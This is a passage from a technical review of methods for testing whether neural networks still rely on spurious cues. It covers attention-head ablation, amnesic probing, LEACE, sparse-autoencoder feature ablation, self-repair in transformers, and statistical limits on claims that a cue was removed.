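Eshuijs and colleagues don't report the effect of switching off random heads from the same layers. Accuracy on the original reviews stays stable, so general damage is an unlikely explanation, but this comparison would show how unusual the chosen heads are. They measure the results in accuracy, which could miss smaller shifts in the margin. Later heads could also compensate for the missing ones (self-repair), making the chosen heads' normal contribution look smaller than it is.

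### How the implementation can change the answer

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested ablation itself on the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words, and addition problems were the unrelated task.

Huang had found an error in an existing program for switching off heads. Each layer has 12 heads, and head *h* produces a list of 64 numbers, **z**_h. The layer multiplies each list by its own matrix W_h and adds up the results:

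layer output = **z**₁W₁ + **z**₂W₂ + … + **z**₁₂W₁₂

To switch off one head, researchers have to set **z**_h to zero before this step. The program instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers in the layer's output. Each of those numbers already combined contributions from all 12 heads, so the program removed a small part of every head's output and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

Across the 144 heads, the effects from the wrong and right versions of the ablation had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The mistake is easy to make because the program still runs and gives plausible numbers. In a study of residual reliance, it could make the heads that carry a cue seem unimportant. A quick check is whether the intervention sets the chosen head's numbers to zero before the multiplication and leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged.

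Accuracy can miss the effect of an ablation. The model got 99.5% of the word sequences right and none of the addition problems. Its accuracy on addition couldn't fall further, and an ablation could make it much less confident about the sequences without changing its answers. Huang therefore used the log probability the model gave to the right answer, which can change in both cases.

**Switching off the chosen heads had a larger effect than switching off random heads.** Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the sequences and tested them on the other half. Switching off one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen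 heads.

The evidence that the effect was specific to word sequences was weaker. Ablating the same heads also lowered the log-probability for addition by about 0.273, which was 0.139 less than the effect on word sequences. Among random sets of heads, 7.8% showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a single larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

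These figures show that heads can easily pass the comparison with random heads and still fail the specificity test, which matters most for a cue. They don't prove that the heads are equally important for both tasks, and in a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the same procedure gave clear evidence of specificity (p = 0.001). Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect could come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs.

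### Removing a direction from the activations

A cue may be spread over many neurons and heads, each of which also does other work. Researchers can then try to remove the cue's direction in activation space and leave every component running. If **w** is a direction of length 1, the edited activations are

**h′** = **h** − (**w** · **h**)**w**

The network then continues from **h′**, and a probe that measures position along **w** can no longer distinguish any inputs.

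*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a test of whether a network uses a property. The researchers trained a probe for the property, removed its direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer. If the network then did worse at its task, it was presumably using the property.

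Removing many directions damages a network regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives some results for BERT, whose last layer had to identify words visible in its input. Its accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing random directions |
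|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing any of the other three properties caused a clearly larger loss than removing random directions. For detailed parts of speech, though, removing random directions alone caused a loss of 38 points, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to the property.

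Elazar and colleagues added a second control, in which they gave the network the removed property back as an extra input and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy mostly recovered, but it reached only 74% for the grammatical relations between words, where the procedure had removed 738 directions. That removal had evidently destroyed other information as well.

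### When the probe's direction includes the core feature

A probe for the cue may partly rely on the core feature, and comparing against random directions doesn't control for this. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on the core feature even when the cue alone would be enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof assumes that the activations store the cue and the core feature in separate coordinates, and that the probe chooses the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest examples. If the core feature helps to separate those examples, giving it some weight increases that distance. The best probe therefore uses the core feature, even though this doesn't make it more accurate.

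Suppose *c* is the core coordinate and *s* is the cue coordinate, and the network answers by the sign of *c* alone, so it ignores the cue. A slanted probe might have the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing it changes the core coordinate to

*c′* = *c* − 0.6(0.6*c* + 0.8*s*) = 0.64*c* − 0.48*s*

Removing the component makes the network's answer depend on the cue. For an input with *c* = 1, the new value is 0.16 if *s* = 1 and 1.12 if *s* = −1. If the core feature is fainter, with *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the value is −0.16 and the network gets the answer wrong. Someone who saw the drop in accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the cue before the removal.

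Kumar and colleagues prove that the first removal either mixes the two features in this way or damages the core feature and leaves the cue untouched. After enough repetitions, the procedure can destroy all the information in the activations.

They confirmed this with classifiers trained on data with only one value of the cue, so that the classifiers couldn't learn to use it. On MultiNLI, with negation as the cue, repeated removal reduced such a classifier to guessing whenever negation was correlated with the label in the probe's data. In an artificial task, stopping early left the classifier sensitive to the cue. When the cue and label agreed on 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall only after several removals, and by then changing the cue in the input moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points.

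Anyone who removes a direction should run the same procedure on a network that doesn't use the cue. If that network's accuracy also falls, a similar fall in the network under test isn't evidence that it relies on the cue.

### Removing fewer directions

Later methods do less damage. *Mean projection* takes the average activation for each value of the property, subtracts the average for all other values, and removes the resulting directions in one step. *LEACE* edits the activations so that no linear probe can recover the property from the data used to fit the edit. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared both methods with repeated probing on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. These are their results for detailed parts of speech, again starting from an accuracy of 94%.

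| Method | Directions removed | Word accuracy after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Repeated probing removed nearly all 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. Removing random directions did even more harm, both here and for grammatical relations, so neither result is evidence that BERT used the property. Elazar and colleagues had found that targeted removal did much more harm than random removal for detailed parts of speech, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mostly to random variation in the procedure. Mean projection and LEACE gave clear results for all three properties tested, because removing the same number of random directions hardly mattered.

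But the newer methods don't solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose *c* and *s* are each +1 or −1 and agree on 90% of the examples. The average of *c* is then 0.8 among inputs with *s* = 1 and −0.8 among the others. The difference between the two groups' averages of (*c*, *s*) is (1.6, 2), which leans towards the core feature even more than the probe in the example above. LEACE has to alter the core feature too, because a probe could otherwise still predict the cue from it.

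As with ordinary probes, the remedy is to use balanced data or inputs that all have the same label. In the example, the difference between the averages is then (0, 2), and removing that direction leaves the core feature intact. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues studied grammatical properties of BERT's inputs, so their experiments don't show how well this works for a spurious cue.

### Switching off features found by a sparse autoencoder

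A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or *feature*, corresponds to one concept that people can recognize. The rewritten activation is

**x** ≈ *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **b**

where **v**_i is the direction of feature *i*, *f*_i is its strength for this input, usually zero, and **b** is a constant. To ablate a feature, researchers set its strength to zero.

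Marks and colleagues used ablation to remove a cue without any data in which the cue and label disagree. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

Marks and colleagues estimated which features affected the classifier's accuracy and found 67. A person looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women. The researchers switched off those 55 features and tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They report how often its answers matched the profession and how often they matched the gender. The first two columns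 below follow from those figures.

| Classifier | Accuracy where gender and profession agree | Conflict accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

Switching off the features raised conflict accuracy by 60 points and lowered accuracy by 7 points where gender and profession agreed. The original classifier therefore relied heavily on them. Marks and colleagues chose the neurons in the fourth row using the balanced data, which gave those neurons an unfair advantage, but switching them off helped much less, apparently because individual neurons mix gender with too much other information.

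The classifier was retrained on the original data, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. It could have relearned the cue from any easily accessible trace of gender, yet conflict accuracy rose further. This is encouraging as a remedy, but the second row better measures how much the original classifier relied on gender.

In a larger model, the same ablation removed the cue but harmed the core task. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with about 30 times as many weights. Accuracy for gender fell from 79.5% to 51.6%, close to chance, but this figure alone doesn't reveal the harm to the core task. Accuracy for profession rose only from 69.6% to 72.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 43.7%. After retraining, profession accuracy reached 94.2% and worst-group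 accuracy reached 92.4%, so the remaining features still contained the information about profession. The original classifier's weights were badly suited to using it without the removed features.

This kind of ablation also can't remove anything the dictionary fails to capture. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and a cue could remain in that missing part.

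### Automated scores for feature ablation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a probe for the cue. The method switches off the features that contribute most to that probe and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, adopted this as its "spurious correlation removal" score. A high score is supposed to mean that the autoencoder has separate features for the cue and the core feature.

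Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score often doesn't measure this. With ten features switched off, scores from repeated runs on the same autoencoder averaged 0.174 but varied so much that two single runs would have to differ by about 0.03 to show a real difference. For two of four autoencoders, the score fell with more training. Chanin also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. When the test switched off many features, better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin advises against using the score at all.

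These faults are in the automated score, so they don't invalidate the experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which a person chose the features and conflict accuracy changed by 60 points. But they make it risky to conclude from a small effect that a network has stopped using a cue, because the autoencoder may lack a clean feature for it. A positive control can test for this by applying the same autoencoder and selection method to a classifier built on the same model.

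## When an ablation changes nothing

If researchers switch off a component that seems to carry a cue and the measured output stays the same, the network may not use the cue. It could also be that they ablated the wrong component, that other components hold copies of the cue, that later components compensated for the loss, or that the outcome measure was too coarse to detect the change. Only the first explanation, that the network doesn't use the cue, fits the claim of full replacement.

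### Two copies of the same cue

Suppose in a picture of a waterbird, the bird itself adds 3 to the margin. Two attention heads, A and B, each detect water, and a later neuron adds 2 if at least one of them does.

| Intervention | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Head A off | 5 |
| Head B off | 5 |
| Both heads off | 3 |
| Water removed from the picture | 3 |

Testing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but switching off both removes the cue's whole influence, as with the two redundant patches of water in the attribution example. If each head instead added 1 directly to the margin, switching off either one would lower the margin by 1.

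Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A network with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Editing the cue in the input is an easier place to start, because if the margin changes, some set of components passes the cue on. Researchers can then overwrite a whole layer and narrow the set down from there.

| Explanation of the null result | Effect of editing the cue on the margin | Test that would support the explanation |
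|---|---|---|
| The network doesn't use the cue | None | The same edit changes the margin of a network known to use the cue |
| Wrong component | Clear | Overwriting a larger set of components changes the margin |
| Copies elsewhere | Clear | Ablating the copies together has a much larger effect than ablating each alone |
| Later components compensate | Clear | The effect appears when researchers hold later components at their original outputs |
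| Measure too coarse | Clear, though accuracy may not change | The ablation changes the margin but not accuracy |

Holding later components at their original outputs also helps distinguish copies from compensation. In the water example, doing this would reveal nothing, because turning off one head doesn't change the later neuron's output.

### Backup heads and self-repair

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied compensation in the smallest GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads help copy the right name to the output, but switching them off lowered that name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads, identified in earlier research, raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the lead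 fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, the ablation would therefore have lowered the lead by about 0.85, three times the observed drop.

A fully dormant backup can be provably indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. One method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the three main heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

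The response depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure fell to 40%. The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Across twelve test cases covering four mechanisms, the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair the head did.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger language model, a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They ablated one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual sentences. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost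 score. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that some researchers had blamed for such backups.

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to separate two kinds of response, and the difference is crucial for a spurious cue. Let *u* be the cue's value and *x* the contribution of the component that carries it, so that *x* = *u* in the intact network. A later component adds *f*, and the output is

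*y* = *x* + *f*

With *erasure*, *f* = −*x*, so the output is always 0. With self-repair, *f* = 0 while *x* is intact and *f* = *u* when *x* is ablated, so the output is always *u*. Ablating *x* changes nothing in either case, even though the cue has no influence on the output under erasure and its full influence under self-repair. Editing the cue in the input distinguishes the two, because the output changes only under self-repair.

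### How researchers measure self-repair, and what causes it

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the change in the right word's logit with the change in the ablated head's *direct effect*, meaning what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This measure doesn't cover everything a head does, because a head that detects a cue and passes the information to later components may have no direct effect on the logit.

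Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text for many heads and in several families of language models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablation, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from normalization. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides its running total by a number *S* that measures the total's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the new divisor *S′* is smaller and everything else counts for more. For a head that affects nothing else, the change is

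Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × Δdirect effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend keeping the divisor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the divisor the most.

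Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in response, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed from one text to another.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is opposition that already exists in the intact network. They start by putting all the usual kinds of ablation on one scale. Let *a* be a component's activation on one input and *a′* its activation on a paired input that differs only in the property of interest. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a′*)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a′* − *a*. Replacing the activation with a value *v* gives a dose of

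λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activations on the two paired inputs, so the component no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 replaces it with the activation from the paired input.

The head in the earlier film-review example outputs 3 for the "positive" actor and 1 for the "negative" one, so its midpoint is 2. The table gives the dose from each kind of ablation.

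| Replacement | Value | Dose with the "positive" actor | Dose with the "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean, both actors equally common | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, nine in ten reviews with the "positive" actor | 2.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Output from a review with the same actor | 3 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output from a review with the other actor | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes the head's signal only if the midpoint is zero. Here it doubles the signal for both actors and reverses it for one of them. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference data are balanced. With the unbalanced data in the table, it leaves 80% of the signal for reviews with the "positive" actor, so a null result for those reviews would be weak evidence.

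Even with balanced data, mean ablation can miss the midpoint of an individual pair. If it does and the component barely distinguishes the two inputs, the dose is large because its denominator, Δ, is small. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues found for mean ablation had a size of 5.1.

To study the response, they asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to different doses and measured how much other neurons and directions in later layers contributed. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later direction *r* was close to a straight line:

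E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r is how strongly direction r responds to the core, and own_r is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral. A direction is a *counterweight* if its slope is negative and a *relay* if it is positive. Of 81 later directions, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no clear slope. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 predicted the contributions at −½ and ½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that switched on only after the core's signal had disappeared would probably not fit such a line.

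Directions whose input weights lined up better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Because these weights are fixed, this supports the view that the coupling exists before any ablation.

### Opposition and backup have different implications

Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin because of a cue, but a neutral ablation of the head lowers the margin by only 1. Another component may have been subtracting 2 all along and stopped when the head was ablated, or an inactive backup component may have started adding 2 by reading the cue from elsewhere.

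| | Counterweight | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Later component's contribution before ablation | −2 | 0 |
| Its contribution after ablation | 0 | 2 |
| Cue's net contribution to the intact margin | 1 | 3 |
| Change in margin after ablation | −1 | −1 |
| Change after ablation with the later component held fixed | −3 | −3 |
| Change in margin after flipping the cue in the input | −2 | −6 |

The formula from Rushing and Nanda gives a self-repair of 2 in both networks. In the network with a counterweight, the small ablation effect is accurate because the cue's net contribution is only 1. In the network with a backup, the ablation effect is a third of the cue's true contribution. Holding the later component fixed reveals the backup but exaggerates the cue's influence in the network with a counterweight. Flipping the cue in the input distinguishes the two cases. The flip should have about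 twice the effect of a neutral ablation if there is only a counterweight, and more than twice if a backup has taken over.

Real components can combine the two roles. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in GPT-2's name task. Seven fitted the straight line, all with negative slopes, so the researchers attribute the reported backup behaviour to coupling that was already active. A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact network. The backups Gong and colleagues studied did so, with a combined direct contribution of 0.57, and supported it more strongly after the ablation.

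Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task in their main experiment, and they chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false". The proportion of counterweights may therefore differ in other tasks. They also don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

### An attention head that looks at the stamp on chest X-rays

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) interpret an ablation that changed nothing as evidence of redundancy. They gave 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Hospital systems had stamped text on many of the images. On one X-ray, head 10 in layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of stamped text in the top-left corner. None of the other 143 heads put more than 12.4% on any patch.

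In 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%), the head's average attention to the corner was more than twice its attention to the centre. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then inpainted the corner to remove the stamp. Attention to the corner fell in 158 X-rays. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 X-rays and hardly changed in the other 77.

They then switched off the head in two classifiers that diagnose chest X-rays and counted how often the predicted label changed. In one classifier, they also switched off the head together with two other heads.

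| Classifier | Heads off | Labels changed, 123 X-rays with corner attention | Labels changed, other 77 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagnostic labels | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia or not | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five diagnostic labels | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

The ablations had about the same effect on X-rays with and without corner attention. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that inpainting had already proved that the stamp's signal was real, so other components must carry copies of it. They conclude that tests of a network's outputs can't detect this kind of shortcut.

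The inpainting experiment shows only that the stamp affects where the head attends. Later layers may not use the information the head takes from the stamp. The head already attended to stamps in a network trained on ImageNet, which has no diagnoses, so that network could not have learned a link between stamps and disease. The head may simply respond to local contrast, which was higher in the corners it attended to.

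The ablations also took place in different networks from the one in which Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head. The head plausibly behaves similarly in those networks, because when they fine-tuned the original network on 200 X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. But they don't report where the head attends in the two classifiers, or whether stamps predicted the labels in those classifiers' training data. If stamps didn't predict the labels, using them would not have helped the classifiers fit the training data.

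The three-head ablation is also inconclusive. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two extra heads because their attention was concentrated, not because they attended to the stamps. Switching off all three heads roughly doubled the number of changed labels, but about equally in both groups, as general damage to the network would. They didn't compare this with switching off random heads. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −11 to +7 percentage points, so the ablation could have had a modest effect specific to the stamped images.

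The decisive test is to run the classifiers on each X-ray with and without its stamp and compare the margins. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had already made the inpainted images, but they report only how the head's attention changed, not whether any diagnosis did. If the margins stayed the same, while those of a classifier known to use stamps changed, the simplest explanation would be that these two classifiers ignore the stamp. If the margins of these two changed, possible explanations for the null ablation would include redundancy and other heads carrying the cue.

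Without that test, the study doesn't establish that the classifiers rely on the stamp. It also can't show that output tests miss the shortcut, because it leaves out the most relevant one.

### Removing information that the task requires

A null result is more puzzling when the right answer depends on the information researchers removed. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, using language inference, the task in MultiNLI. The sentences in each pair differed in a single phrase. For example, "I own an animal" follows from "I own a dog", but "I don't own an animal" doesn't follow from "I don't own a dog". The right answer depends only on the relation between the two phrases and on whether the context reverses the direction of inference.

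The researchers removed each of these features from the network's final representation, using the repeated probing of Elazar and colleagues, then passed the result to the last classification step. The table shows the change in accuracy for two versions of RoBERTa, both about 80% accurate before the removal.

| Information removed | Change in version 1, in points | Change in version 2, in points |
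|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Type of context | −0.09 | 0 |
| Combination of the two | +0.32 | −1.67 |
| The right answer itself | −1.57 | −16.53 |

Removing the right answer is a positive control. In version 1, even this removal lowered the score by less than two points, so the test was too weak to show whether the network used the other features. In version 2, the control had a clear effect, so the small losses from removing the other features need another explanation. Earlier layers may already have combined the relation and the context into an answer, so that the last step no longer uses either one separately. This explanation is less convincing for the small loss from removing the combination of the two, because the combination fully determines the answer.

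Rozanova and colleagues suspect that they removed too little and that the remaining directions held much of the same information. The features had only a few possible values, so the probes identified few directions to remove. Removing small numbers of random directions had no effect either, so the usual comparison with random directions was uninformative.

They therefore tried the opposite intervention, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. As they added these directions back step by step, accuracy for the combination and the answer itself rose much faster than with random directions. Accuracy for the relation rose almost as fast as for those two, but accuracy for the context rose little faster than with random directions. This test shows which directions are enough for the last step to classify correctly, but not whether the intact network depends on them. The random comparisons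 also varied so widely that three random directions sometimes matched the original accuracy, so a single random set would have been misleading.

### Highly ranked heads that seemed to matter less than random ones

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a null result from ablating attention heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The study ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another. It then switched off the top heads and measured how well attention scores could predict which genes respond when experimenters suppress another gene. The AUC for this prediction was 0.704 before any ablation.

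| Heads switched off | Fall in AUC, highest-ranked heads | Fall in AUC, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Ablating the highest-ranked heads never produced a statistically significant fall, but ablating 20 random heads did produce one (p < 10⁻⁸). Kendiukhov concludes that the highest-ranked heads are less important than random ones and that the relevant information is spread redundantly across the network.

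The random results are too erratic to support the comparison. Switching off 50 random heads had almost no effect, and only one of three random sets of five heads had a significant effect. The tiny p-value for 20 random heads comes from testing a single set on 280 suppressed genes, so it shows that this set had an effect but not that random sets usually do.

The outcome measure is a bigger problem because it came from the model's attention weights, not its predictions. The AUC before ablation was 0.704, the same as the study's score for attention in layer 13. Switching off every head in layer 14, or the block of neurons in layer 15, changed the AUC by exactly zero. This would happen if the AUC were calculated from layer 13, because later components can't affect an earlier layer. Attention matched known gene regulation best in the late layers, so some of the highest-ranked heads may also have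 been too late in the network to affect the AUC.

Those heads did affect the model's own output. When Kendiukhov made their attention uniform instead of switching them off, the logits changed 23 times as much as they did when random heads got the same treatment. An effect of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check whether the ablated component comes before the point of measurement.

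## Judging a claim that the cue has been fully replaced

AI agents trained with rewards can learn to call a search tool because of a tag in the prompt, even for mathematics problems. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that an extra reward for calling tools only when necessary "effectively eliminates" this habit. Tool choices driven by the cue fell to near zero, and accuracy didn't drop. An author making such a claim, or a reviewer judging one, can proceed as follows.

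1. Write down which of the five claims is at stake, which kinds of input it covers, and how small an effect counts as none.
2. Edit the cue in a network known to use it. If the margin doesn't shift clearly, stop, because the test can't detect reliance.
3. Make the same edits with several baseline networks, trained without the correlation, to see how much the edit disturbs a network that had no reason to learn the cue.
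4. Edit the cue in the network under test, on both clear and faint inputs, and check whether the shift is within the limit.
5. If the claim is about internal components, overwrite them. If it is about later training, train the network further.

### Which claim, and how small an effect counts as none

A near-zero rate of cue-driven tool calls supports the claim that the tag rarely decides which tool the agent uses, but the tag could still make a search call more likely without changing the choice. *Spurious Tool Use* reports that the agent's habit of searching when it saw the tag was clear when at least 80% of the tagged training examples were paired with the search tool, and largely absent at 70% or below. The paper suggests a threshold effect. However, an influence that grows smoothly with that percentage would also produce a threshold in choices, because it changes a choice only once it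 outweighs the other influences. Measuring the log-odds of a search call with and without the tag would distinguish the two explanations.

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so anyone claiming full replacement has to choose a limit on the remaining effect. One way is to base the limit on the errors the cue could cause. If errors are acceptable only on inputs whose core part is below 0.1, the cue part should be at most 0.1, so reversing the cue should produce a shift of at most 0.2. A fixed percentage of the positive control's shift is easier to choose but harder to defend, because the limit becomes looser the more the control relied on the cue.

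The author should set the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick one that the network happens to meet.

### Positive controls and baseline networks

The best positive control is usually an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, saved when the network still followed the cue. If there is none, the author can train a network on data with a planted cue. Either control may rely on the cue so heavily that even a crude test would detect it, so it helps to add a control whose reliance is only slightly above the limit. One way to make one is to take a network that stores the cue separately and scale down the cue neurons' last-layer weights.

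Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) illustrate why a baseline is needed too in *Stable but Wrong*. They added a small patch to the automobiles in CIFAR-10 during part of training. Adding the patch to pictures of other objects then changed 33.5% of the network's predictions. After further training on correctly labelled pictures of automobiles without the patch and other objects with it, the figure fell to about 10.1%.

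In a matching network that had never trained with the patch, the figure was only 1.2%, so the patch covering part of the picture explains little of the remaining 10.1%. The corrected network kept about 28% of the original excess, (10.1 − 1.2)/(33.5 − 1.2). Zhang and colleagues claim only a reduction for this experiment. Some of the remainder may be newly learned, because the patch appeared only on objects other than automobiles in the correction data and so became a cue for "not an automobile". The direction of the shift in the margin would show whether this happened.

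One baseline network is not enough, because training runs differ. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared networks that were supposed to have forgotten one class of images with ten networks trained from scratch without that class. One measure was the similarity between two networks' activations, where 1 means that both arrange the images in the same way. Among the ten retrained networks, this similarity ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84.

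They resampled the ten networks 10,000 times and recalculated this range each time. They reported a detected difference if a tested network fell outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, no sign of a difference if it did so in 5% or less, and an inconclusive result otherwise. These three verdicts are also useful when testing for reliance on a spurious cue, because they separate a lack of evidence from evidence of no difference.

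Yong and colleagues also tested a retrained network outside the ten. It showed no sign of a difference on five of six measures, and the result on the sixth was inconclusive. This network is a check for false alarms, although they call it a positive control. The original network, which had learned the class, is a better check on whether the measure can detect a difference. Its similarity to the retrained networks was 0.58, well outside their range.

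### What zero failures can show

Suppose a network makes no errors on 300 conflict inputs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For *n* inputs, it is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model has no failures on 300 conflict inputs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.99%, so it could still be failing on about one conflict input in a hundred. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at the same confidence level would take 2,995 inputs without a failure.

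Some common methods don't show this uncertainty. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 got none of 200 addition problems right, and Huang gives a 95% interval from 0% to 0%. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. Because all 200 results were failures, every resample contains only failures. The formula above instead gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the success rate.

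The formula also assumes independent inputs. If the 300 inputs are 30 photographs with ten backgrounds each, and a network tends to succeed or fail on all versions of a photograph, the limit is closer to 9.5%. If only six of the 300 have a faint core feature, a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on those inputs. An author should therefore include many faint inputs and report their results separately. The author can create them by lowering the contrast or shrinking the object, as long as people can still recognize the label.

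### Testing whether the shift is small enough

A small or noisy experiment will often miss a real effect, so a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as the limit, and checks whether the data rule this out.

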